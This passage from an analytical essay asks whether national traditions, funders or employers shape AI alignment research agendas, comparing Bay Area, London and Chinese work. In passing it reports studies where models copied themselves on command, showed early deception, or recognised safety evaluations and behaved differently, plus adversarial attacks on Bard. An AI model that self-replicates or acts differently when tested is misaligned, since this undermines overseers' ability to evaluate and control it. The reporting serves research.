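Government funding mostly doesn't show the differences we might expect if national traditions shaped which agendas governments backed. Canada, Australia and the EU together provided about two-thirds of the $97 million that the genealogy lists for evaluations. Their universities are quite different, but all three governments apparently wanted to find out what AI systems can do.

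The categories may exaggerate this agreement. The genealogy lists the Canadian institute's whole budget, $36.5 million, under evaluations, but Arb Research also lists the institute as a funder of unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

Safeguarded AI is the best candidate for a national agenda, because no other government in the genealogy made a comparable investment in formal guarantees. But it is a single programme that a few officials decided to fund. It would become evidence of a tradition if British universities created permanent posts in the subject and kept them after the programme ended. Government priorities can also change quickly. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

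### Where the founders studied

The careers of nine people who started or led well-known agendas help to separate education from employers.

| Person | Agenda | Education | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Long-term risk | Sweden; doctorate in London | Yale, Oxford |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Agent foundations | Self-taught, United States | MIRI |
| Stuart Russell | Value learning | Oxford; doctorate at Stanford | Berkeley |
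| Paul Christiano | Human feedback | MIT; doctorate at Berkeley | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, US government |
| Jan Leike | Human feedback, scalable oversight | Germany; doctorate in Australia | Oxford, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Irving | Debate | United States; doctorate at Stanford | OpenAI, DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute |
| Chris Olah | Mechanistic interpretability | Canada, no degree | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
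| Buck Shlegeris | AI control | Australia | MIRI, Redwood |
| Beth Barnes | Evaluations | Cambridge | DeepMind, OpenAI, METR |

All except Bostrom worked in the Bay Area, and five of those eight grew up and began their education outside the United States. American schooling therefore can't be the main reason the Bay Area's agendas were distinctive. The list is short and includes only people whose agendas succeeded, so it can't show how often people with the same education chose something else.

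Leike's career fits the idea that employers influence researchers' methods. His doctorate was a theoretical study of idealised learning agents, but his education evidently didn't tie him to theory, because he switched largely to experiments at DeepMind. He may have switched because DeepMind had the computers and engineers, or because neural networks had improved so much by then.

Leike's agenda then moved with him between employers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for aligning superhuman AI, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both left. Arb Research found no named successor there in 2025, and Leike was leading work on scalable alignment at Anthropic. By contrast, OpenAI still had an interpretability team in 2025, years after Olah left, so that agenda no longer depended on its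 founder.

Irving, an American, helped to propose debate at OpenAI in 2018 and then moved to London, first to DeepMind and later to the government's institute. His move may explain much of Britain's current strength in debate research.

Russell's centre, CHAI, is the best example of a research school. His former student Dylan Hadfield-Menell now runs a group at MIT, and Arb Research's review lists both men under assistance games, the theory behind the robot and its owner. Rohin Shah also took his doctorate at CHAI but went to DeepMind, and the review lists him under training methods and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. These two students' careers are only weak evidence that university posts help people keep an agenda they might drop at a company.

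### The mix of agendas in 2025

By 2025 most of the workforce was studying or adjusting trained models. Arb Research's staff estimates are very rough, and some span a factor of ten.

| Agenda | Full-time workers | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards around models in use | over 100 | 6 |
| Sparse coding, which looks for readable features in activations | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
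| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Emergent misalignment, in which training on one bad habit causes others | 10–50 | 17 |
| Tiling | 1–10 | 4 |

At least as many people work on safeguards as on sparse coding, but far fewer safeguards papers are listed, probably because companies build safeguards mainly for their own products. Counting papers would therefore overlook one of the larger groups, and the error would be greatest in cities where companies do most of the work.

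Each entry in the review took about two hours of work. AE Studio, a company listed there, complained that the titles given for its papers were invented. Individual entries therefore need checking, but mistakes like this are unlikely to change the order of the largest and smallest groups.

According to the review, the hubs' main employers, Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, both have teams for interpretability, control, evaluations and overseeing AI work that people can't easily check. Transformer describes people in the two hubs as closely connected through jobs, friendships and online forums, so it isn't surprising that they chose many of the same problems.

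Some differences between the companies remain. Anthropic, in San Francisco, has teams for its models' character and welfare, and DeepMind, in Britain, has a working group that uses causal diagrams to study what a system has an incentive to do. These differences are better explained by the companies and the people they hired than by the countries they are in. OpenAI is also in San Francisco, but the review lists no team for character or welfare there.

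## Interviews, surveys and collaboration networks

The only way to learn how researchers came to think that one problem mattered more than another is to ask them or watch them work, since staff lists and grants show only where they work and who pays them. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, is the best-known attempt.

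Ahmed had noticed people with these interests as a graduate student at Berkeley. They were a tight cluster, well placed for influence but outside the mainstream. She told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she wanted to record what happened after FTX's founder began giving them large sums in 2022.

### How newcomers learn which problems matter

Ahmed and colleagues call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied four places where it spreads its ideas, most of them run by the community itself. They chose to describe this one community in detail and leave neighbouring ones aside, so we can't tell whether its reliance on reputation is unusual. The physicists who learned Feynman's diagrams from Dyson, for example, also depended on a small circle of acquaintances.

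**Career advice and forums.** The paper opens with an imagined computer science student at an American university who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and decides to work on AI risk. The student ends up building language models at a tech company and reading safety research on the forums after work. Advisers in this network rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, so newcomers see a ranking of problems before they choose a method.

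*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes a computer science graduate student who said he had at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. His technical education had pointed him away from the field, but he changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the welfare of future people counts.

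Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive affect which agendas seem worth starting. Someone who expects it in five years has little reason to begin a mathematical programme that needs twenty. Someone who expects it in fifty years might think that experiments on today's models will soon be obsolete. If most people in a community read the same forecasts, they will tend to rule out the same agendas.

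Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. That paper listed five problems, including scalable oversight and "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. An engineer can work on reward hacking without having read any philosophy, which makes a list like this easy for researchers in other countries to adopt.

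The sponsor of a prize competition picks the question, and entrants work on it before they know whether they will be paid. If 100 people each spend a week competing for a single $10,000 prize, the sponsor gets 100 weeks of work on its question for $100 a week. Some entrants will presumably keep working on the question afterwards.

### Criticisms and replies

Ahmed thinks this community has a lot of influence and very little accountability. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors took money from FTX's fund to get out of a term's teaching and considered it an ordinary grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. She also described forum posts in which people advised each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. She thinks the field needs disclosure rules like those for research funded by the tobacco industry, so that outsiders can see when a few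 funders are crowding out other voices.

Insiders have responded to the charge of insularity in different ways. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, argued in 2016 that no academic field had expertise in advanced AI, so there were no outside experts to defer to. One interviewee told Taillandier and colleagues that critics had "rightly criticized us for not having a professional background", but thought that members had largely made up for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also accepts much of the criticism and proposes new rules, such as requiring research materials to be shared publicly.

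Karnofsky's argument was reasonable when he made it, but it is much weaker now that universities publish thousands of safety papers. His foundation also paid academics to enter the field, which an insular community would be unlikely to do.

Some evidence suggests that people can belong to the community without sharing its beliefs. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the company. Émile Torres, a former insider and now a fierce critic, has contacts at DeepMind who work on specific problems but reject the worldview that Torres thinks inspired the company's founding. So the community may influence agendas mostly by making work on certain problems respectable and well paid, and less by converting people.

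Academic incentives pushed the other way, at least for a while. A computer science professor told Taillandier, who did her original interviews between 2016 and 2021, that working more on AI safety would cost him funding and mean he could support fewer students. He was in much the same position as the young German geneticists who needed a chair in zoology. His incentives may well have reversed since.

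### An English-speaking network

Ahmed emphasises the "hegemonic influence of the United States" and, more recently, of Britain, and says that researchers rarely ask how non-Western societies approach AI. By contrast, Taillandier and colleagues call effective altruism a transnational movement rather than a Californian one, with advocates across the United States and Europe. They drew their AI safety material from interviews in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London.

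The reversal of one funding decision supports the transnational description. In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, in Berkeley, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. Open Philanthropy, a foundation in San Francisco, reversed this position in 2015. Karnofsky credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was written in Oxford, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

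But "transnational" can suggest a wider spread than the evidence shows. All four places in Taillandier's interviews are English-speaking, and surveys of effective altruists find that most live in the United States or Britain. Most of the interviews also took place before governments became large funders in 2023.

The network did inherit one research tradition, analytic moral philosophy, though it isn't a national one. The philosophers whom Taillandier and colleagues associate with effective altruism, including Peter Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, work in this tradition. They state premises precisely, test them on imagined cases, and are comfortable comparing the welfare of very different beings on one scale. This approach is much more common in English-speaking universities than in French ones. It helps to explain why people in the founding hubs thought AI risk was worth devoting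 their careers to. It explains much less about which research agendas they then chose, since the same moral argument is compatible with agent foundations, interpretability or debate.

Taillandier and colleagues compared AI safety with two other causes, tropical diseases and cultured meat, rather than comparing cities, so they could not determine how much the cities differed.

### The divide between safety and ethics

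Roytburg and Miller looked for a different boundary, between AI safety and AI ethics. In their account, ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions, while safety researchers focus more on controlling very capable systems. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers.

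They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 counts as "pure" safety, 0 as "pure" ethics, and anything in between as mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and is mixed. They classified 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher; the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

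| Link between co-authors | Out of every 100 links |
|---|---|
| Safety with safety | about 47 |
| Ethics with ethics | about 36 |
| Safety with ethics | about 17 |

If authors had ignored the divide when choosing partners, roughly half the links would have connected authors on the same side, so 83% is far above chance.

The three percentages fit together exactly if no link involves a mixed author, but Roytburg and Miller classify 2,328 of their 4,564 repeat authors (51%) as mixed. They apparently either dropped the mixed authors from the calculation or assigned each one to a side. If they dropped them, the 83% describes only about half the repeat authors and leaves out those most likely to work across the divide.

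Their claim that a few people connect the two communities is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 53% when the safety and ethics labels are randomly shuffled among authors, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cuts the share of the top 1% to zero, but this was inevitable because the top 1% is only about 46 people.

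A more convincing result is that five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. The two communities are further apart than chance would predict, but far from isolated.

### What the divide means for countries

Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by topic, not country, so their study doesn't directly compare national traditions. But the United States is a leading producer of research on both safety and bias. Many safety researchers and bias researchers must therefore share a country, and often a university, so their nationality can't explain why they chose different topics.

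Academic discipline is a more likely influence than national tradition. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Alignment has older roots in control theory, the engineering of systems that correct their own behaviour, though most of its members today are people worried about existential risk. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Wiener was American, as are many critics of algorithmic bias, so calling either AI ethics or alignment the American approach would be arbitrary.

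Countries can still differ from one another when the field is divided within each of them. Harwood found two styles of genetics within Germany and could still ask whether each was more common there than in America. Similarly, safety might make up 60% of the combined field in one country and 40% in another. Geography could even explain part of the 83%, if people mostly write papers with nearby colleagues and countries differ in which side they favour.

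Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so anyone could check this by adding each author's country and recalculating the figure for American authors alone. If it stayed near 83%, differences between countries would explain little of the divide. Running the same calculation on two neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, would also help show whether the divide is unusual. Specialists usually write papers with others in their own field, and most of the resulting gaps are not considered schisms.

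### Surveys of AI researchers by region

Surveys can compare regions directly, and one seemed to show a large difference between Asian and North American researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asian respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within 30 years, and North Americans within 74 years.

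The survey grouped people by where they took their first degree, so it could in principle show an effect of education that publication counts miss. But respondents who stayed in Asia also had different employers and read different news, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of education unless it separates them from those who moved.

The answers also depended on the wording of the question, even more than on the respondents' region. Respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of every job about 120 years away. These are nearly the same event, so respondents evidently didn't have firm dates in mind.

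When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the estimate for the whole sample was 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey the year before and almost as early as the Asian respondents' estimate in 2016. The estimate may have moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered, but either way the 44-year regional gap from 2016 is no guide to regional opinion today.

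Even current data showing a regional gap in timelines would be only indirect evidence about agendas, because a belief that human-level AI is close could lead one person to work on evaluations and another on AI control. Most respondents to the 2023 survey said safety research should have higher priority, but their answers don't show which kind of safety research they wanted. No survey seems to have asked researchers trained in different regions to rank alignment agendas, though doing so would be cheap and fairly informative.

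Long interviews could help explain why researchers pick one technical agenda over another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 such interviews with AI safety experts, but they are little help here because the interviewer deliberately avoided technical details to discuss what the field as a whole is trying to achieve.

### Traweek's study of physicists

Nobody seems to have published a field study comparing alignment groups in different countries. Particle physics has such a study in *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988), for which the anthropologist Sharon Traweek observed physicists at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, and at KEK, its counterpart in Japan.

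One of her main comparisons was between their detectors, the huge instruments that record what happens when particles collide. American groups built much of their own equipment and kept modifying it. Japanese groups worked closely with industrial companies, which built detectors meant to run reliably for years, partly because Japanese physicists could get a large sum to build a detector but had little to spend on changing it later. Traweek also found that the Americans thought of a research group as like a sports team, with the leader as coach, while the Japanese model was closer to a household in which senior members had lasting duties to junior ones.

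Physicists at the two laboratories were studying the same particles and could read each other's results. They differed in how they built things, organised groups and trained students, and a count of their papers by topic would have missed nearly all of these differences. The same could be true of alignment. Researchers in two countries might pursue identical agendas and still differ in how readily a junior researcher can tell their team leader that an experiment is pointless.

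A similar study of alignment would need to follow groups working on the same agenda, preferably including two offices of one company in different countries, to hold the employer constant. The observer would record how people pick their next problem and what persuades them to abandon one. Much of this discussion now happens in private company channels, so getting permission to observe it may be harder than it was at a publicly funded accelerator.

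## China as a comparison case

China is the most informative country to compare with the founding hubs. Thousands of AI researchers there trained at Chinese universities, work for Chinese employers and apply for Chinese government money. Western donors have had much less influence on them. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that foreign non-profits can work in China only if they register an office or file their project through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. If a few donors were the main reason researchers in Berkeley and London chose similar problems, Chinese researchers should have chosen different ones.

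The comparison has a serious limit, because Chinese researchers drew on alignment work from abroad. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised the government on AI, published an article with colleagues on the risks of human-level AI. They summarised approaches to alignment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The comparison can therefore show what researchers with different institutions do with agendas that others proposed first, but not which agendas they would have invented by themselves.

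### How Concordia AI counted Chinese papers

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance, keeps the most detailed record of this research. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It includes only papers about large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. Output rose from about six papers a month to nearly 15, for a total of roughly 130.

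Alignment was the largest category and included work on human feedback, unlearning and getting groups of AI agents to follow social norms. Robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to disrupt it, was also well represented. Few papers were about interpreting frontier models.

The shortage of interpretability papers comes partly from Concordia's selection rule, which excluded much Chinese interpretability research because it used smaller models. Interpretability researchers everywhere like small models because they are easier to analyze, so the same rule would also exclude a lot of American work. Without an American count made in the same way, we can't tell whether China was unusual.

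Concordia also took its categories from taxonomies by Dan Hendrycks in San Francisco and his co-authors. It would have put a Chinese agenda with no American counterpart under the closest American heading. It would have left out a mathematical paper about idealised agents, because such a paper isn't about a frontier model. The dataset is useful for seeing how much Chinese researchers do in familiar areas, but not for finding an unfamiliar tradition.

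Some research groups are hard to classify as Chinese or foreign. Concordia identified 11 key groups, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. One belonged to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but the researchers who did the relevant work were based in the United States. Another was at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

### Where the robustness work came from

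China is probably strong in robustness research because it already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, so it had many people with the right skills. Researchers first studied robustness mainly in image recognition, where altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a model mistake one object for another.

The Statistical AI and Learning Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing is an example of how researchers applied those skills to language models. In 2017, a team from the group won two events in an international competition on fooling image classifiers. In 2023, members of the group and the company RealAI altered pictures so that several openly available models misread them, then showed the altered pictures to Google's chatbot Bard. Bard described 22% of them wrongly, even though the researchers had no access to its internals.

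This is about as close as the Chinese evidence comes to showing a research school shaping a safety agenda. The group kept its method through a change in technology and applied it to a new kind of model. But the method did not originate in China. Researchers at Google and American universities had described these attacks on neural networks in 2013, and Google researchers organised the competition.

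### What had changed by 2026

Concordia's July 2026 edition counted 57 papers for April 2026, up from about 36 for June 2025, according to EconoTimes. The edition identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, co-authored about a tenth of the papers.

The American podcaster Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026, met many of the people doing this work, and reported in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that interpretability research was growing. One paper from March 2026 looked inside language models for the origin of "moral indifference", a gap between how well a model behaves and what it represents internally. Another offered a general way to find the parts of a model responsible for safe behaviour. So the weakness Concordia saw in 2024 probably did not reflect a lasting Chinese dislike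 of interpretability research.

Labenz thought he could find an American counterpart for practically every Chinese paper he discussed. But he had picked about ten titles to illustrate the similarity, from a literature growing by more than 50 papers a month. A fairer test would draw papers at random from both countries, remove the names and ask experts to guess where each came from.

He did notice a stronger emphasis on robots. One group showed in November 2025 that small disturbances could make robot-control models fail, and proposed a defence five months later. American groups do similar work, and China's large robotics industry could explain the emphasis, as Japan's could.

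### Peking University's four principles

In October 2023 a team led from Peking University published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which organises the field around four principles. AI systems should behave as intended in unfamiliar or hostile conditions (robustness), reason in ways people can understand (interpretability), be open to human direction and correction (controllability), and respect the norms and values of society (ethicality).

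The survey also divides alignment into two halves. "Forward" alignment means training a system to have the right goals, and "backward" alignment means checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. The results of the checks then guide the next round of training.

"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" lists robustness, interpretability, control and ethics as the four goals of alignment. The first three would appear in most American or British surveys too. Including ethics is less usual, since safety and ethics researchers in the West mostly write papers with others in their own field. But it would be a stretch to call this a Chinese view of alignment. Researchers at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon helped write the survey, and Yang Yaodong, who leads the Peking University group, took his doctorate at University College London. Gao Wen, who had helped to summarise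 Bostrom's work two years earlier, was also an author.

### Risk evaluations in Shanghai

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in 2024 that safety and capability should rise together, following a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Labenz often heard mention of the 45-degree line, but he judged that Chinese models were still visibly below it.

The laboratory and Concordia turned this idea into a procedure in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developer predicts a planned model's capabilities, tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model that approaches one needs more safeguards and oversight before work continues. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, such as making harmful biological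 agents easier to obtain and spread, and crossing one can stop further development or public release.

The framework's overall design closely resembles the safety policies of Western AI companies, which also attach precautions to thresholds. The biology tests it recommends, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, came from American organisations. But while OpenAI and Anthropic each publish their own policy, a state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise wrote the Chinese framework for other developers to copy. Labenz suspects that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job.

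The laboratory also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. According to the newsletter Import AI, the results resembled those of Western laboratories, with the models showing some risk of helping with weapons and early signs of deception and self-replication. We should expect similar results when people run similar tests on similar models, whatever their culture, so the choice of tests is better evidence of shared priorities than the results are.

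Researchers at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, studied self-replication in more detail in December 2024. They gave two open models, one American and one Chinese, the software tools to act on a computer and told them to make a working copy of themselves. The American model succeeded in 50% of trials and the Chinese one in 90%. The researchers said this crossed a "red line". Chinese and Western scientists had agreed at a meeting in Beijing that March to treat self-copying without human approval as a red line, so the agenda came partly from a joint meeting and can't be attributed to either country alone.

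### Superalignment

OpenAI used the word "superalignment" for the work of Leike and Sutskever's team on superhuman AI. In December 2023, OpenAI researchers studied a small version of the problem by letting a weak model, standing in for human supervisors, train a strong one. They found that the strong model usually outperformed its teacher because it didn't copy all of the teacher's mistakes.

In February 2024, Yang's group at Peking University published a related method, which *The State of AI Safety in China* lists as "weak-to-strong correction". They trained a small model to rewrite a larger model's answers to be more helpful and less harmful. The small model takes only the question and the answer as input, so it can correct a model that its users can't retrain. This is attractive to a university with few computer chips, but it would also appeal to any company that wants to save money.

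By early 2025 the Chinese literature included several more papers on superalignment, as well as work on scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). A gap of a few months between American and Chinese work is much shorter than the years Soviet physicists took to adopt Feynman's diagrams. The gap was shorter because OpenAI posted its results online, where Chinese researchers could read them the same day.

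### The word *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. English speakers usually distinguish AI safety from AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack. Concordia translates the Chinese term as "safety/security" when the context doesn't show which is meant. An official who calls for more research on AI *anquan* might want political censorship, protection from hackers, or ways to stop a model from escaping human control.

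Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for the effects of such differences in official policy documents from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through texts from the European Union, the United States and China, and counted which terms appeared together. To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

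$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here p(x) and p(y) are the proportions of windows that contain each term, and p(x,y) is the proportion that contain both. Suppose "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows, "stability" in 50, and both together in 20. We would expect them to appear together in five windows by chance. The ratio inside the logarithm is 4, and the score is 1.39/3.91, or about 0.35. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they never appear apart.

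| Texts | Terms most closely tied to "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | stability (0.24), testing (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to optimise, and China as part of the infrastructure of society. As they had predicted, *anquan* appeared near "stability".

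The Chinese result is weaker than this summary suggests. "Stability" ranked only narrowly above "testing", and "society", another predicted neighbour, wasn't in the top five. Translation also affects the comparison because *anquan* covers everything an English writer would call security. Comparing it with "safety" alone should therefore show some difference even between governments with identical aims. Counting "safety" and "security" as one word in the English texts would remove that problem.

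### Do policy words reach research agendas?

Official priorities influence some Chinese research. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot that could affect public opinion. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values". A 2025 national standard lists 31 kinds of risk to check. Companies therefore need tests of values and content, and researchers have reason to build them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, for example, covers Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness.

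The American think tank SCSP argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Chinese developers worry more about politically sensitive content than about any future capability, because they could lose their business over a violation. It also thinks researchers who study frontier risks have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. If so, regulation should shape research most strongly inside companies. Consistent with this, industry associations' projects in 2024 were mainly about content and data security.

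University research follows official priorities less closely. The Concordia newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, while Chinese researchers were publishing on deception by AI systems. A later issue described a report by a state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, but academics continued to study it.

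The meaning of *anquan* also doesn't explain why the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, changed its safety tests so quickly, since the word's meaning stayed the same throughout. In April 2024, CAICT's safety benchmark included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. A year later, the update reported only on hallucination, according to the newsletter ChinAI. In 2026, CAICT widened the benchmark again to cover frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. New products had more influence than the word's meaning in at least one area. The arrival of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, prompted several agencies to issue warnings and write standards for agents.

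Policy has at least one direct route to research. Zhou, the Shanghai laboratory's director, also chairs the working group that writes national AI safety standards, and AI Safety in China lists vice-chairs from CAICT, from a research institute of the police ministry, and from other security bodies. But researchers can also influence policy through such a group. At its first meeting, Zhou urged members to prepare for frontier risks before they arrive.

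### Computing power and English papers

American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) describes an AI sector adapting to the shortage. The shortage should push researchers towards projects that need little computing power, such as writing a benchmark, attacking a finished model or correcting its answers. All three are common in Chinese safety research, but also at Western universities, which can't afford to train large models. Limited computing power may therefore explain why Chinese safety research resembles academic research, but it wouldn't explain any distinctively Chinese traits.

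The best explanation for why Chinese and Western researchers work on similar topics is that they read the same English papers. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where researchers put the logos of METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute on their slides as inspiration. Speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 paper on "resilient" AI cites the Western agenda on formal guarantees in its opening paragraph. One large technology company told Labenz that it uses an AI agent to summarise the American safety debate every day.

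Labenz was particularly struck by a talk on confining dangerous knowledge to a few removable parts of a model. The method closely resembled one that AE Studio and Anthropic had just published, and he took it for an independent discovery. It may have been, but the paper that introduced the underlying idea had been online since October 2024. Independent discovery would be better evidence that the technology itself leads people to the same agendas, but checking for it requires dated notes or citations, as with the two 1916 proofs in set theory.

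Chinese philosophy seems to have had almost no influence on alignment research there. Labenz asked repeatedly whether anyone was trying to base alignment on Confucian thought and found nobody. One professor told him that their generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy, because "We're all engineers." As a visitor, Labenz relied on interpreters and mostly met people interested in foreign work, so he could have missed something published only in Chinese. Still, the professor's answer is a reason to be cautious about inferring researchers' methods from their country's classical philosophy.

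Labenz found a preference for clear rules and reliable obedience over giving an AI system a good character of its own. This might differ from the approach at Anthropic, which has a team for its models' character, but it isn't obviously different from the United States as a whole, where other developers and many safety researchers also put obedience first.

The institutional difference is easier to establish. Labenz found no Chinese equivalent of the American non-profits that can pursue an unusual idea for years with funding from one rich donor. Universities do most of the safety research instead, and their researchers need results that colleagues and journals will accept. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether people there talked over lunch about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and the professor was surprised that Americans did.

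MIRI, with a self-taught founder and no university behind it, would have had great trouble starting in such a system. Chinese institutions therefore probably affected which agendas could begin there, though they didn't stop researchers from adopting agendas that Western groups had already made respectable. The barrier may be getting lower, since speakers at the Tsinghua launch said the hub's money came from neither the government nor the university.

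### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese and Western researchers have also written research priorities together. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reported "a high level of expert agreement" among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia were the lead writers. Five of the 14 steering committee members, including Zhou and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, worked at Chinese organisations.

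The document divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and preparing society for failures. Its urgent topics include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards that users can't easily remove from openly released models. Chinese groups already work on the first topic. A May 2025 paper that Labenz discusses found that models can recognise a safety evaluation and behave differently during it.

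The agreement is real but easy to overrate. The organisers invited people who wanted to cooperate, and a long list lets everyone include a favourite topic without giving anything up. Two contributors could both endorse interpretability and evaluations even if one would spend 80% of a budget on interpretability and the other would spend 80% on evaluations. China Media Project also objects that talk of consensus hides how differently the Chinese state understands safety and security. A survey asking each contributor to divide 100 points among the topics, with averages published by country of training and by employer, would show much more than their signatures do.

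The sources on Chinese convergence also overlap. Concordia compiled the paper counts, helped write the Shanghai framework and the Singapore document, and supplied the database that Labenz used. Its staff promote international cooperation, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. This doesn't make Concordia's counts wrong, and it publishes the dataset so others can check it. But several reports of similar priorities are weaker evidence when the same small organisation contributed to most of them.

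## Complexity theory, program logic and two alignment agendas

Chinese researchers mostly took up agendas that had begun elsewhere, so China offers little evidence about where agendas come from. Debate and guaranteed-safe AI offer more. Both borrow their mathematics from theoretical computer science, and computer scientists have argued for almost fifty years that Americans and Europeans do theoretical computer science differently. If training shapes alignment agendas, that difference should appear in these two.

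### Algorithms in America, logic in Europe

In *On the fact that the Atlantic Ocean has two sides* (1977), an open letter to an international working group on programming, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed that Europeans tend to justify science by its beauty and consistency, and Americans by its usefulness. He also pointed out that Americans started building computers soon after the war, and that many of their computer science departments grew out of electrical engineering. Continental Europeans, he wrote, could at first only afford to think about computers, and their departments started later, within mathematics. He couldn't remember ever seeing an American grant proposal for more than three years of work. He acknowledged that "a European attitude" was partly a fiction and apologised for it in advance.

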